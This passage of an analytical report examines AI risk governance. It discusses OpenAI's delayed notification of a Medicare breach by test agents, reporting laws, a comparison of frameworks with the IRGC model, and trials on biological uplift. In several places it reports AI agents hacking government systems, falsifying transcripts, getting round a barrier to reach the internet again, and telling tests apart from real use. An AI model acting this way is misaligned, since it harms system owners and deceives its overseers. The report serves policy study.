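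The government also wanted some control over publication. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. An affected organisation may need time to fix a weakness before others hear about it. That reason for delay was weaker once the portal was offline, although staff were still examining their records. The public learned of the breach from Albanese later that month.

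### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Investigating before raising an alarm can be reasonable, since a vague warning can waste the recipient's time, and Services Australia needed several days to confirm the problem. But the agency could have started that work in August.

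KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his second explanation, that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That would be normal for a software flaw. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI had told the developer of the internal software about a flaw its agents had exploited, a day after responders discovered the damage. But an agent entering a government system also raises questions for ministers, and a technical mailbox was a poor way to reach them.

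Notification had improved by the time of the hearing. OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, a speed Kwon attributed to real-time monitoring of models in training. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

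### Which legal duties applied

No AI reporting law clearly covered these incidents. The EU Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. The AI Office also could not yet enforce the Act when the agents breached Hugging Face. The companies reported incidents to the European Commission, though the Commission learned of some from the press.

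California's SB 53 was in force. It makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, but none of the companies reported any such harm. The falsified transcripts might count as deceiving the developer, because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. To be reportable, the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder to argue. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot request them to check whether either company filed one.

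The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Australia did not specifically require AI developers to report such incidents, and HeadTopics reports that the Medicare breach did not break any current law. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court has tested that conclusion.

New York's and California's laws require a report to a state authority, so their deadlines would have shortened the Medicare delay only if that authority had passed the report on to Services Australia. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email.

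### Australia's response

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review or its findings, so the public cannot see the review's assessment of the agencies' own delays.

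EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not create a duty or set a start date. Albanese went further in his announcement, promising a new AI safety regulator and national standards that would make notification compulsory. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists other possible duties for developers, including publishing their safety frameworks and allowing independent assessments of their models.

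The parliamentary inquiry has since made 46 recommendations. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), they include clear reporting deadlines and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems and activities. The inquiry also recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise a company based on certain information it was required to report, though they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on other evidence.

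This protection would give companies less reason to hide an incident that nobody else has noticed, which matters because the Medicare breach might otherwise have stayed secret. But a regulator may find little evidence beyond the report in such a case, so a company could avoid a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it on time. One way to limit this would be to protect only the report and require developers to keep complete test records, which the regulator could demand and use separately.

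## How the frameworks compare with the IRGC model

Besides deadlines for reporting incidents, the table covers how each framework appraises risk, whom it involves and who decides which risks are tolerable, with IRGC's model as the reference. The entries describe what each text requires or recommends, which may differ from what happens in practice.

| Framework | Appraisal | Participation | Disclosure | Who decides what is tolerable, and with what force |
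|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRGC (reference) | Scientific risk assessment plus concern assessment | Wider for uncertain and ambiguous risks | A principle, with no required documents | Decision-makers and stakeholders; voluntary |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effects on the organisation's objectives | People the organisation chooses to consult | Left to the organisation | The organisation; voluntary |
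| NIST AI framework | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Outside feedback; affected communities "as necessary" | Internal records and information for users | The organisation; voluntary |
| Nanomaterials framework and proposed council | Physical hazards, plus social and economic impacts | Industry, science, authorities and civil society | A public portal; no new duties for companies | Existing regulators, with advice from the council; voluntary framework |
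| EU law on GMOs | Effects on health and the environment | Public comments on the data and the scientific opinion | Risk assessment and most studies published | The Commission and member states; binding |
| OECD framework | Foresight and technology assessment | From informing people to designing policy with them | A value, with no required documents | Governments, without a set verdict; voluntary |
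| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Severe risks from the most capable models | Outside evaluators; affected people optional | Full files for the regulator, limited summaries for the public | The company, subject to challenge, recall and fines |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities in a few areas | Mostly staff, with some outside evaluators | A published policy; the rest varies | The company, which can change its policy |
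| California, New York and Illinois laws | Whatever the developer's framework commits it to | No required consultation on frameworks or releases | Published frameworks and reports, with redactions; incident reports for the state | The company; the state enforces its promises |

Some of these entries are open to dispute:

- NIST advises organisations to stop development when risks are unacceptable, but the organisation judges when that is, so the entry remains "voluntary".
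- The nanomaterials row describes the council's blueprint, which nobody carried out.
- The GMO row describes ordinary applications. From 2028, gene-edited plants in category 1 will skip the risk assessment.
- Foresight counts as appraisal in the OECD row because it informs decisions about a technology, even if nobody estimates the probability of harm.
- The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, but no official has to approve the release of a general-purpose model, so the company makes that decision.
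- Illinois's auditors do not appear under participation because they check whether a company kept its promises, not whether the risk is worth taking.

### Who studies people's concerns

The IRGC framework is the only one in the table that makes concern assessment a standard step. The OECD framework comes closest, because participatory technology assessment can produce the same findings if a government chooses to use it. The nanomaterials projects studied social and ethical impacts, which overlap with concerns but are not the same. ISO and NIST recommend consultation, and the EU Code mentions surveys only as an example of how to gather evidence. EU law on GMOs lets people state their concerns but does not require anyone to find out how widely others share them.

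IRGC's own assessments can lack detail, however. In a worked example on automated cars, its concern assessment reports that most people are in favour, that some would prefer not to use the cars themselves, and that attitudes are changing quickly. It gives no figures and does not mention pedestrians, who face the risk without riding in the cars.

### Positions on the escalator

IRGC's escalator starts with regulators and industry experts, then adds external scientists, affected stakeholders and finally civil society. Most of the AI frameworks are near the bottom. A company can write its safety framework without involving even a regulator. Under the state laws, a regulator takes part mainly by receiving documents. The EU Code reaches the second step because it expects outside evaluators to take part in testing.

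The ISO and NIST frameworks don't set a level of stakeholder involvement, so an organisation can consult widely or hardly at all. The OECD framework can reach the highest level in the IRGC model if a government chooses. The nanomaterials council would have reached that level by design. EU law on GMOs reaches it by letting anyone comment, but for category 1 plants the law involves only regulators and experts.

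The escalator describes who takes part but not how much influence they have. IRGC's *Stakeholder Involvement*, a guide to methods, separates communication, which aims to inform people or change their behaviour, from consultation, which collects their preferences or consent. In co-determination, participants commit themselves to a solution or share in regulating the risk. EU law on GMOs provides only for consultation, because an objector can write to the Commission but has no vote. The council's roundtables would have come closer to co-determination, but regulators could have ignored the positions agreed there. None of the eight frameworks gives the people at risk a direct share in the decision about a particular product.

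### Legal force, participation and disclosure

The table as a whole does not support the suspicion that organisers invite everyone because nothing depends on the result. Three of the eight entries aim to bring in civil society (nanomaterials, GMOs and the OECD), and two of them, the nanomaterials council and the OECD framework, are voluntary. Three of the other five are also voluntary, and with only eight hand-picked cases the difference in proportions is too small to be meaningful.

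Strong disclosure is not clearly linked to narrow participation either. Only the EU's GMO and AI laws and the US state laws require disclosure. The EU and state AI laws involve few outsiders, but so do the ISO, NIST and company frameworks, which do not require disclosure.

The frameworks differ more by the technology they cover than by whether they are legally binding. Every framework written for AI, voluntary or binding, leaves it to the developer to involve affected people. EU law on genetically modified organisms shows that legislators can combine a binding decision with wide disclosure and public comment, although votes under that law often ended in deadlock.

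### When the developer assesses its own risk

IRGC's separation of appraisal from management matters most when the developer would otherwise do both. EU law on GMOs separates them most clearly, with EFSA assessing the risks and the Commission and member states making the decision. The developer still produces most of the evidence, so the judgement is more independent than the data. The SPICE stage gate and the nanomaterials blueprint also separated advice from decisions.

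For advanced AI, the same company tests the model, interprets the results and approves the release. NIST accepts internal assessors, and they can help, as can executives who challenge decisions, but both work for the company, which profits from the release. The AI Office can challenge the company's judgement, but possibly only after the model is on sale.

### Does disclosure produce accountability?

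*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) sets out the argument for disclosure in automated decisions. If an organisation reveals how its system decides, people can contest errors and expose bias, and the organisation has a reason to check the system before others do. Disclosure could prompt this check even if hardly anybody reads the document, as long as the organisation expects that someone might.

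Research on governments gives this argument some support. De Renzio and Wehner, in *The Impacts of Fiscal Openness*, reviewed 38 studies of budget disclosure and public participation in budgeting, published between 1991 and early 2015. Openness was consistently associated with better budgets and governance, but only a handful of studies convincingly showed that it caused improvements such as lower corruption. The association may instead arise because well-run governments publish more. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* examines efforts to improve public services in developing countries. Some made officials more accountable, some had no effect, and some provoked a backlash that left officials less accountable to citizens.

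The effect of disclosure depends largely on whether readers can act on what they learn. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, a book with 18 case studies, reports that the most effective US policies produce accurate information that people use in routine decisions. For example, a diner who sees a poor hygiene grade can eat somewhere else. On corporate emissions, Leuz's *Can Transparency and Public Pressure Help Mitigate Environmental Externalities?* emphasises how accessible the information is and how much pressure the public can put on companies. Someone endangered by an AI model they have never used has no comparable way to avoid the risk.

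*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three further problems with AI disclosure: the required information may not serve the law's purpose, its accuracy may go unchecked, and publishing it may not change what developers do. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information. That statement does not tell a patient whether a company used her medical record. For that, she needs a way to submit the record and get a yes or no. Outsiders also struggle to verify the general statement, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

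Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. If a tool recommends 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the auditor reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide whether the law covers them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law.

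The audits that do appear may be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone could find it fair even if a recruiter rejects most of the women it recommends.

This evidence supports disclosing information to someone who can check it and has the power to respond. EFSA and the Commission together can do this for GM crops, and the AI Office can do it for AI models. The public can do much less with a company's published framework, although journalists and researchers can use it to put pressure on the company.

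### Does participation improve decisions?

Most of the research concerns environmental decisions. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* notes that people often assume the benefits of participation but rarely prove them, and that improvements depend heavily on the quality of the process. *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, by Newig, Challies and colleagues, describes five groups of mechanisms that link participation to environmental results, and acknowledges that participation may also do harm. For instance, residents may supply knowledge that officials lack, or they may bargain away a protection that mainly benefits others.

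In 305 environmental decisions from 22 Western democracies, participants' power to shape the decision was the most reliable predictor of strong environmental provisions, even after researchers accounted for what the responsible agency had wanted. More intensive communication predicted stronger conservation measures but not stronger protection of human health. Participants' views on the environment also mattered a great deal, so a group that cares little about the environment may use its influence to weaken a plan.

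These findings count against the kind of participation most of the frameworks offer. A company that invites comments but makes the whole decision itself gives participants little of what predicted success. However, the comparison measured the content of plans, agreements and permits rather than the later state of a river or forest. Challies, Newig and colleagues, who surveyed 307 cases, add that researchers have paid little attention to whether officials use and implement the results of participation.

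It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Reality Check* (2025) that standard AI tests measure a model's immediate answers and miss what happens when people use it at work or school. They expect outsiders to reveal harms that developers did not foresee and to strengthen accountability. The argument is plausible, particularly for gradual harms such as over-reliance, but they did not test it in this position paper. People who use a chatbot can describe how it affects them but have no comparable experience of an AI-assisted biological attack.

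### Studies of public input on AI

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of collecting policy ideas from people with no professional link to AI. Forty Americans read short stories, written by GPT-4, about harms that AI might cause in the news media five years in the future, then proposed what should happen and who should do it. Merging similar ideas and removing those that policy could not implement left 228 proposals covering ten harms. Another 86 Americans then rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how urgent they considered them.

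| Who should act | Share of all 228 proposals | Share of the five highest-priority proposals for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Participants often thought of government first but gave proposed government actions lower priority. They ranked fact-checking, transparency and education high, and bans and strict limits on AI low. The proposal that technology companies should ask users' consent before training personalisation software on them came up only once in the first survey, but average agreement with it in the second was 6.24 out of 7. As with "GM Nation?", collecting ideas was a separate task from measuring support for them.

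The participants came from an online survey platform and were not a representative sample. They agreed with most of the proposals, which makes small differences in ranking less meaningful. The researchers chose the harms, and replaced three of the ten highest-scoring ones with harms they considered easier to address through policy. Some proposals were impractical or dangerous, such as letting governments punish people for spreading false information. Barnett and colleagues presented their summaries for policymakers as a proof of concept, so the study cannot show that public input changed a policy. They asked people what they wanted done, but did not ask how much risk they would accept.

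A citizens' assembly could examine that question in more depth. Organisers select a group that resembles the population, give its members information and let them deliberate, sometimes on several weekends over up to nine months. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), typically only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited accept. Organisers can correct for age or sex, but those who accept may still be unusually interested in politics.

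*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that assemblies often pass on only recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members support. This gives officials clear advice, but it could hide a 60–40 split over an AI risk, the kind of disagreement a concern assessment should reveal. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. Elsewhere the link to government may be weaker, and the recommendations are not always binding.

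A nine-month assembly is too slow to judge each new model. It would be better suited to a lasting question, such as how high a probability of a mass-casualty attack any developer may accept. Regulators could then apply the answer to many models, if someone had the authority to make it a rule.

### Are the frameworks converging?

The frameworks are becoming more alike in their vocabulary and paperwork. Basabe found broad agreement among risk frameworks in 2016, and IRGC mentions a European agreement on technology risks that builds on both the IRGC model and ISO 31000. For advanced AI, the EU Code and the three state laws all call for a written safety framework, an account of the risk assessment and prompt reports of serious incidents.

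Governments can agree about documents and still disagree about authority. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in business management, compared AI governance texts from 2017 to 2024 and found a rights-based approach in the EU, a market-driven one in the United States and a state-centred one in China, although all three placed more emphasis on regulation over time. Du relied heavily on counting how often the texts mention particular subjects, which is a weak guide to what governments enforce. The texts also predate the US state laws, which have since added binding duties to the American approach.

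The table gives more reason to doubt that the frameworks are fully converging. The EU decides whether a company may sell a GM crop, but lets AI developers judge their own models. It is also removing risk assessments for some gene-edited plants while adding requirements for AI developers. The AI rules have converged mainly on having developers explain their own risk limits. If more governments copy this approach, the frameworks will become more similar, but they still won't define how much risk is too much.

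### Where IRGC is the weaker model

IRGC lists scarce data as a failure of risk assessment but gives assessors no way to obtain data that a company withholds. EU law on GMOs gives them one by requiring companies to notify EFSA of their safety studies in advance. The state AI laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, whereas IRGC only asks people to communicate openly and in good time.

IRGC counts a lack of legal responsibility as a failure, but it cannot assign responsibility or impose penalties. EU and state AI laws provide for penalties, which give developers some reason to comply.

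IRGC also asks managers to monitor results and revisit decisions, but its steps do not include an outside check. Illinois's annual audit is narrow, but it may reveal that a company stopped testing early, which even a well-organised stakeholder workshop probably would not.

It would be unfair to expect the IRGC framework, a voluntary guide, to do what a statute does. IRGC describes the framework as modular and compatible with other models, so legislators can add disclosure duties, penalties and audits without changing its steps. They could also add a concern assessment to the AI laws. For example, the AI Office could survey Europeans about the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, and require companies to explain how the results affected their limits.

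## Where risk frameworks fit advanced AI poorly

Legislators could give IRGC's steps legal force, but people would still need data and methods to carry them out, and for advanced AI they often lack both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It describes 39 unsolved problems and sorts them into three kinds.

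| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clash with established risk management | 19 | How to combine different AI risks into one decision about a model |
| Poor implementation of accepted practice | 12 | How to keep outside assessors independent of the developers that pay them |
| No scientific or technical consensus | 8 | How to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it stays removed |

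More staff and stricter enforcement could solve many of the implementation problems. The clashes are harder to resolve, because methods that suit a reactor or an aircraft may not suit a general-purpose model. The counts are only a rough guide, since Ziosi and colleagues did not aim for a complete list, and they warn that a short list in one area may mean that researchers barely understand that area.

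To keep the work manageable, they left out communication and consultation, which IRGC includes in every step. They ask how developers can involve affected people in planning, and they include the public among those who should help define the criteria for acceptable risk. They name developers, regulators, standards bodies and various experts to apply those criteria and judge a model's overall risk, but not affected people.

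### Two risks in the IRGC steps

Signatories of the EU Code must assess the risks of people misusing AI to make biological weapons and of humans losing control over AI. Both risks cause difficulties at every step of IRGC's framework, but the difficulties differ between the two.

**Pre-assessment.** For biological misuse, people can describe the harm but struggle to define what the system includes. A model may give little help by itself but much more once another company connects it to specialised software. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

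For loss of control, even the chain of events is hard to describe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, states that the conditions that could trigger such catastrophic risks are insufficiently understood. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett examined techniques for this kind of problem in 2023 and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, considered fishbone analysis useful where uncertainty is high. Analysts using it start with a bad outcome, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers, and work backwards to possible causes, such as excessive permissions or ignored alerts. But Koessler and Schuett warned that the technique handles feedback poorly. It would not easily show, for example, how two competing companies might each shorten their tests because the other had done so.

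**Appraisal.** Researchers can test in experiments whether AI helps people with laboratory work, but they have no comparable record of severe losses of control. The incidents of 2026 show how agents can get around safeguards, but not how often this would lead to a lasting loss of control.

Tests are also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An AI model may therefore behave differently under test, unlike a peanut, which contains the same allergen whether or not an inspector is testing it.

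Concern assessment is easier. Social scientists can study what people value and fear about both risks without knowing how likely either is.

**Characterisation and evaluation.** To judge whether a risk is acceptable, decision-makers have to compare it with some limit. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which do not specify a probability of harm. A developer can also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several industries use safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. This is a particular problem for loss of control, where unknown causes may matter most.

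**Management.** Developers can try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Some evidence suggests that this works for complex scientific subjects. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable because users can often recover it. Training a model to refuse requests also has limits. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading developers.

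IRGC's last step also assumes that managers can monitor a risk-reduction measure and correct it, which they might not be able to do after a serious loss of control. They therefore need a working way to interrupt the system before that happens. Testing an off switch on a model that doesn't resist being shut down is only weak evidence that the switch would work on a model that does.

### Is "risk" the wrong concept?

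Federico Faroldi argued in 2024 that neither current definitions of risk nor the AI Act's risk-based approach suits general, agent-like systems. The strength of the objection depends on the definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 combines the probability of harm with its severity, but nobody has a reliable probability for loss of control. ISO 31000 ties risk to an organisation's objectives, but most of the people harmed by a loss of control would be outside the organisation.

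IRGC's broader definition of risk covers uncertain consequences for anything that humans value. People value being able to direct the systems they depend on, so loss of control counts as a risk even if nobody can estimate its probability. However, the definition does not include a way to measure that risk.

AI agents fit less well into IRGC's distinction between hazard and exposure. A kitchen can reduce exposure to peanuts by using separate pans, and the hazard does not change in response. An agent may look for a way around a new barrier, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet again after a repair. An assessor estimating the effect of such a barrier therefore has to consider how the agent will respond. Burglars and hackers also adapt, and security analysts already plan from an attacker's point of view.

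Faroldi's objection has more force against the AI Act's classes, which depend on how a system is used. An agent asked to fill a vacancy might search the web, write an advertisement, rank the applicants and send emails. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, but the other tasks may not be, and the agent can switch between them without anyone selling or installing a new product. Ziosi and colleagues likewise note that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into one category, and that companies may exploit the definitions to reduce their duties.

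The Act partly avoids this problem through its separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how the model is used. But an agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it interacts with. A company could assess the model thoroughly and still know little about the risk of a particular deployment.

### When the limit falls inside the uncertainty

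Some industries do have numerical limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. With numbers like these, a regulator could check whether a risk falls in IRGC's red, yellow or green zone.

To apply such a limit to biological misuse, a regulator would need to know how much AI increases the risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on part of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could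 use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and values below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

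Now suppose that a regulator will tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that a novice carries out a mass-casualty biological attack, and that the risk without AI is 0.8 in 10,000. Both figures are invented. Multiplying the second by the estimates from the trial gives these results:

| Multiplier | Yearly risk with AI | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 0.59 in 10,000 | Below |
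| 1.4 (central estimate) | 1.12 in 10,000 | Above |
| 2.62 (high end) | 2.10 in 10,000 | Above |

A developer could cite the low end to support release, and a critic could cite the other two results to oppose it. The starting figure matters as much as the experiment. If the risk without AI were 0.3 in 10,000, even the high end would give only 0.79 and the model would pass. Nobody knows the real starting figure nearly this precisely.

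The multiplication itself is also questionable, because success on a laboratory task is not the same as yearly risk:

- **Attempts:** participants with AI were more likely to start tasks, so AI might also encourage more people to attempt an attack. Twice as many attempts would double the risk even if nobody became more skilled.
- **Number of steps:** if AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. But if a novice could not get past one further step, with or without AI, there would be no increase at all.
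- **Missing steps:** the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not carry a single project through from start to finish.
- **Different people and models:** most of the real risk may come from trained people rather than novices, and newer models may help more.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The calculation shows what a regulator would have to know before a numerical limit could settle a decision. A safety margin would make the decision easier without improving that knowledge. If the regulator halved the limit to 0.5 in 10,000, for example, all three results would fail.

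### Small increases and separate risks

Some companies consider only marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and a baseline such as a rival's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow unnoticed. In the example above, suppose the risk starts at 0.8 in 10,000 and each new model raises it by 10 per cent. The first two models bring it to 0.88 and 0.97, and the third takes it past the limit to 1.06, although all three developers could truthfully report a small increase.

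Adding up different risks is also difficult. A model with a 0.9 in 10,000 risk of biological misuse and a 0.9 in 10,000 risk of loss of control would pass a separate test for each risk, but the chance of at least one disaster would be close to 1.8 in 10,000 if the risks were independent. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks rarely explain how to judge the combined risk.

Some industries accept a larger risk in one place if they achieve an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For AI, someone would have to decide whether fewer cyberattacks could compensate for more discrimination. No one can answer that question by measuring the risks better, so it belongs in IRGC's evaluation step, with the people affected taking part.

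### Evidence that ages quickly

Two new AI models came out during the eight-week biology trial, and Hong and colleagues had to add them partway through. They published their results six months after the trial ended. A regulator who waited for such a trial before every release would always be judging an older model.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that new models can arrive faster than researchers can study the old ones.

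Faster tests only partly solve this problem. A written biology exam takes hours rather than weeks, but models that do well on such exams may not help a novice in a laboratory. Participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual skills that are hard to describe in text. Developers could use quick tests to decide when to run a slower, more realistic one, and treat the last realistic test's result as provisional until then.

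### Information too dangerous to publish

An information hazard is the risk that true information could help someone cause harm. Safety researchers and attackers may want the same details. IRGC calls for communication to be as open as possible, but the people deciding how much to disclose must already know how the information could be used.

Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the ethical risks and authorised publication. The paper describes the tasks and success rates in some detail, which shows that an experiment on a dangerous subject need not be kept secret. But two funders, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. An independent board would give outsiders more reason to trust a decision to withhold results.

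Secrecy also affects who can check a company's work. Outside evaluators may need deep access to a model, but a developer may reasonably fear that granting it could lead to theft or leaks. Ziosi and colleagues describe secure facilities and graded access as possible solutions, but find no agreement on how much access is enough. Evaluators sometimes need secrecy too, since a developer that knows the test questions could train its model to pass.

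These arrangements let a few vetted people examine the evidence. Everyone else has to judge the risk partly on trust, which fits poorly with IRGC's widest form of participation. Citizens could still discuss how much risk to accept and who should bear it, because they don't need to see a laboratory protocol to do so.

### People nobody can list

When a technology is familiar, organisers can list the people it affects. For self-driving cars, one standard cited by Ziosi and colleagues lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the products that will contain it, let alone everyone those products will affect. An outbreak caused by misuse could also reach people who have never heard of the model.

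IRGC's escalator matches participants to the type of risk, which is difficult when the affected group is potentially everyone. Inviting organised groups would leave out people who don't belong to one. Random selection, as in a citizens' assembly, avoids the need to list affected groups but works less well across borders. A model released in California could harm people in Kenya, and no existing assembly both represents the two places and has authority over the developer.

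### What 272 experts expected

Where past data are missing, assessors can ask experts for estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

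For each of 24 risks in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world continues as before, and once assuming governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss or an equally grave harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy.

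Without new measures, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For cyberattacks and weapons, including biological weapons, it was 21 per cent, falling to 12 per cent with pragmatic measures. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions, one route to a loss of control, measures reduced it from 17 to 9 per cent. Spread evenly over five years, a 12 per cent risk is about 2.5 per cent a year, or 250 times the invented limit of 1 in 10,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experts also counted cyberattacks and purely financial losses.

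There are good reasons not to treat these percentages as measurements. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants were experts on AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that worried people may have been more likely to take part. Participants may also have imagined different measures, because the study's description of "pragmatic" was deliberately brief. Forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, estimated a chance of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

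Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is plausible for industries with numerical limits on risk, but the IRGC framework sets none. The participants also estimated harm without being asked how much of it society should accept.

The answers about responsibility depend less on exact probabilities. Participants rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panel member and head of technology at an AI governance company, told TechTarget that this mismatch was one of the study's biggest lessons. Airline passengers also depend on aircraft makers and regulators, but aviation has compulsory standards and liability rules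 that give those parties strong reasons to prevent crashes.

Even with pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Three of them were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Most company safety frameworks do not cover these risks, and a developer cannot remove them by training a model to refuse requests. TechTarget similarly argues that governments tend to act first on dangers that fit existing security policy.

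### Imperfect management or precaution

Defenders of risk management can accept most of these difficulties and still argue that an imperfect process is better than none. The biology trial supports this argument. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks, but the real figures were far lower in both groups. Although the trial was inconclusive, it corrected that expectation, and Hong and colleagues could say that an average effect above 2.6 on a typical task was unlikely for the models they tested.

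Governments can also take many basic measures, such as setting up arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements of this kind.

The argument fails if a weak process leads people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A company might release a model because its safety case looks rigorous, even though the evidence covers only the dangers its staff thought of. Imperfect management is therefore safer when results are reported with their uncertainty and a poor estimate cannot be used as permission to proceed. In the calculation above, reporting only the low figure of 0.59 would be worse than not doing the calculation.

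Under a precautionary rule, a lack of proof of harm is not a reason to proceed when the harm could be severe and irreversible. The developer in the example would have to show that even the high estimate was below the limit. That estimate is 2.10 in 10,000, which is above the limit, so the developer would have to add safeguards, restrict access or gather better evidence. Some companies have taken a similarly precautionary approach. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

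The main objection to precaution is that it also harms people. A delayed model might have helped doctors or scientists, and no model could be released if any imaginable disaster were enough to stop it. A strict rule also favours developers who can afford large trials, since more participants usually mean a narrower uncertainty interval.

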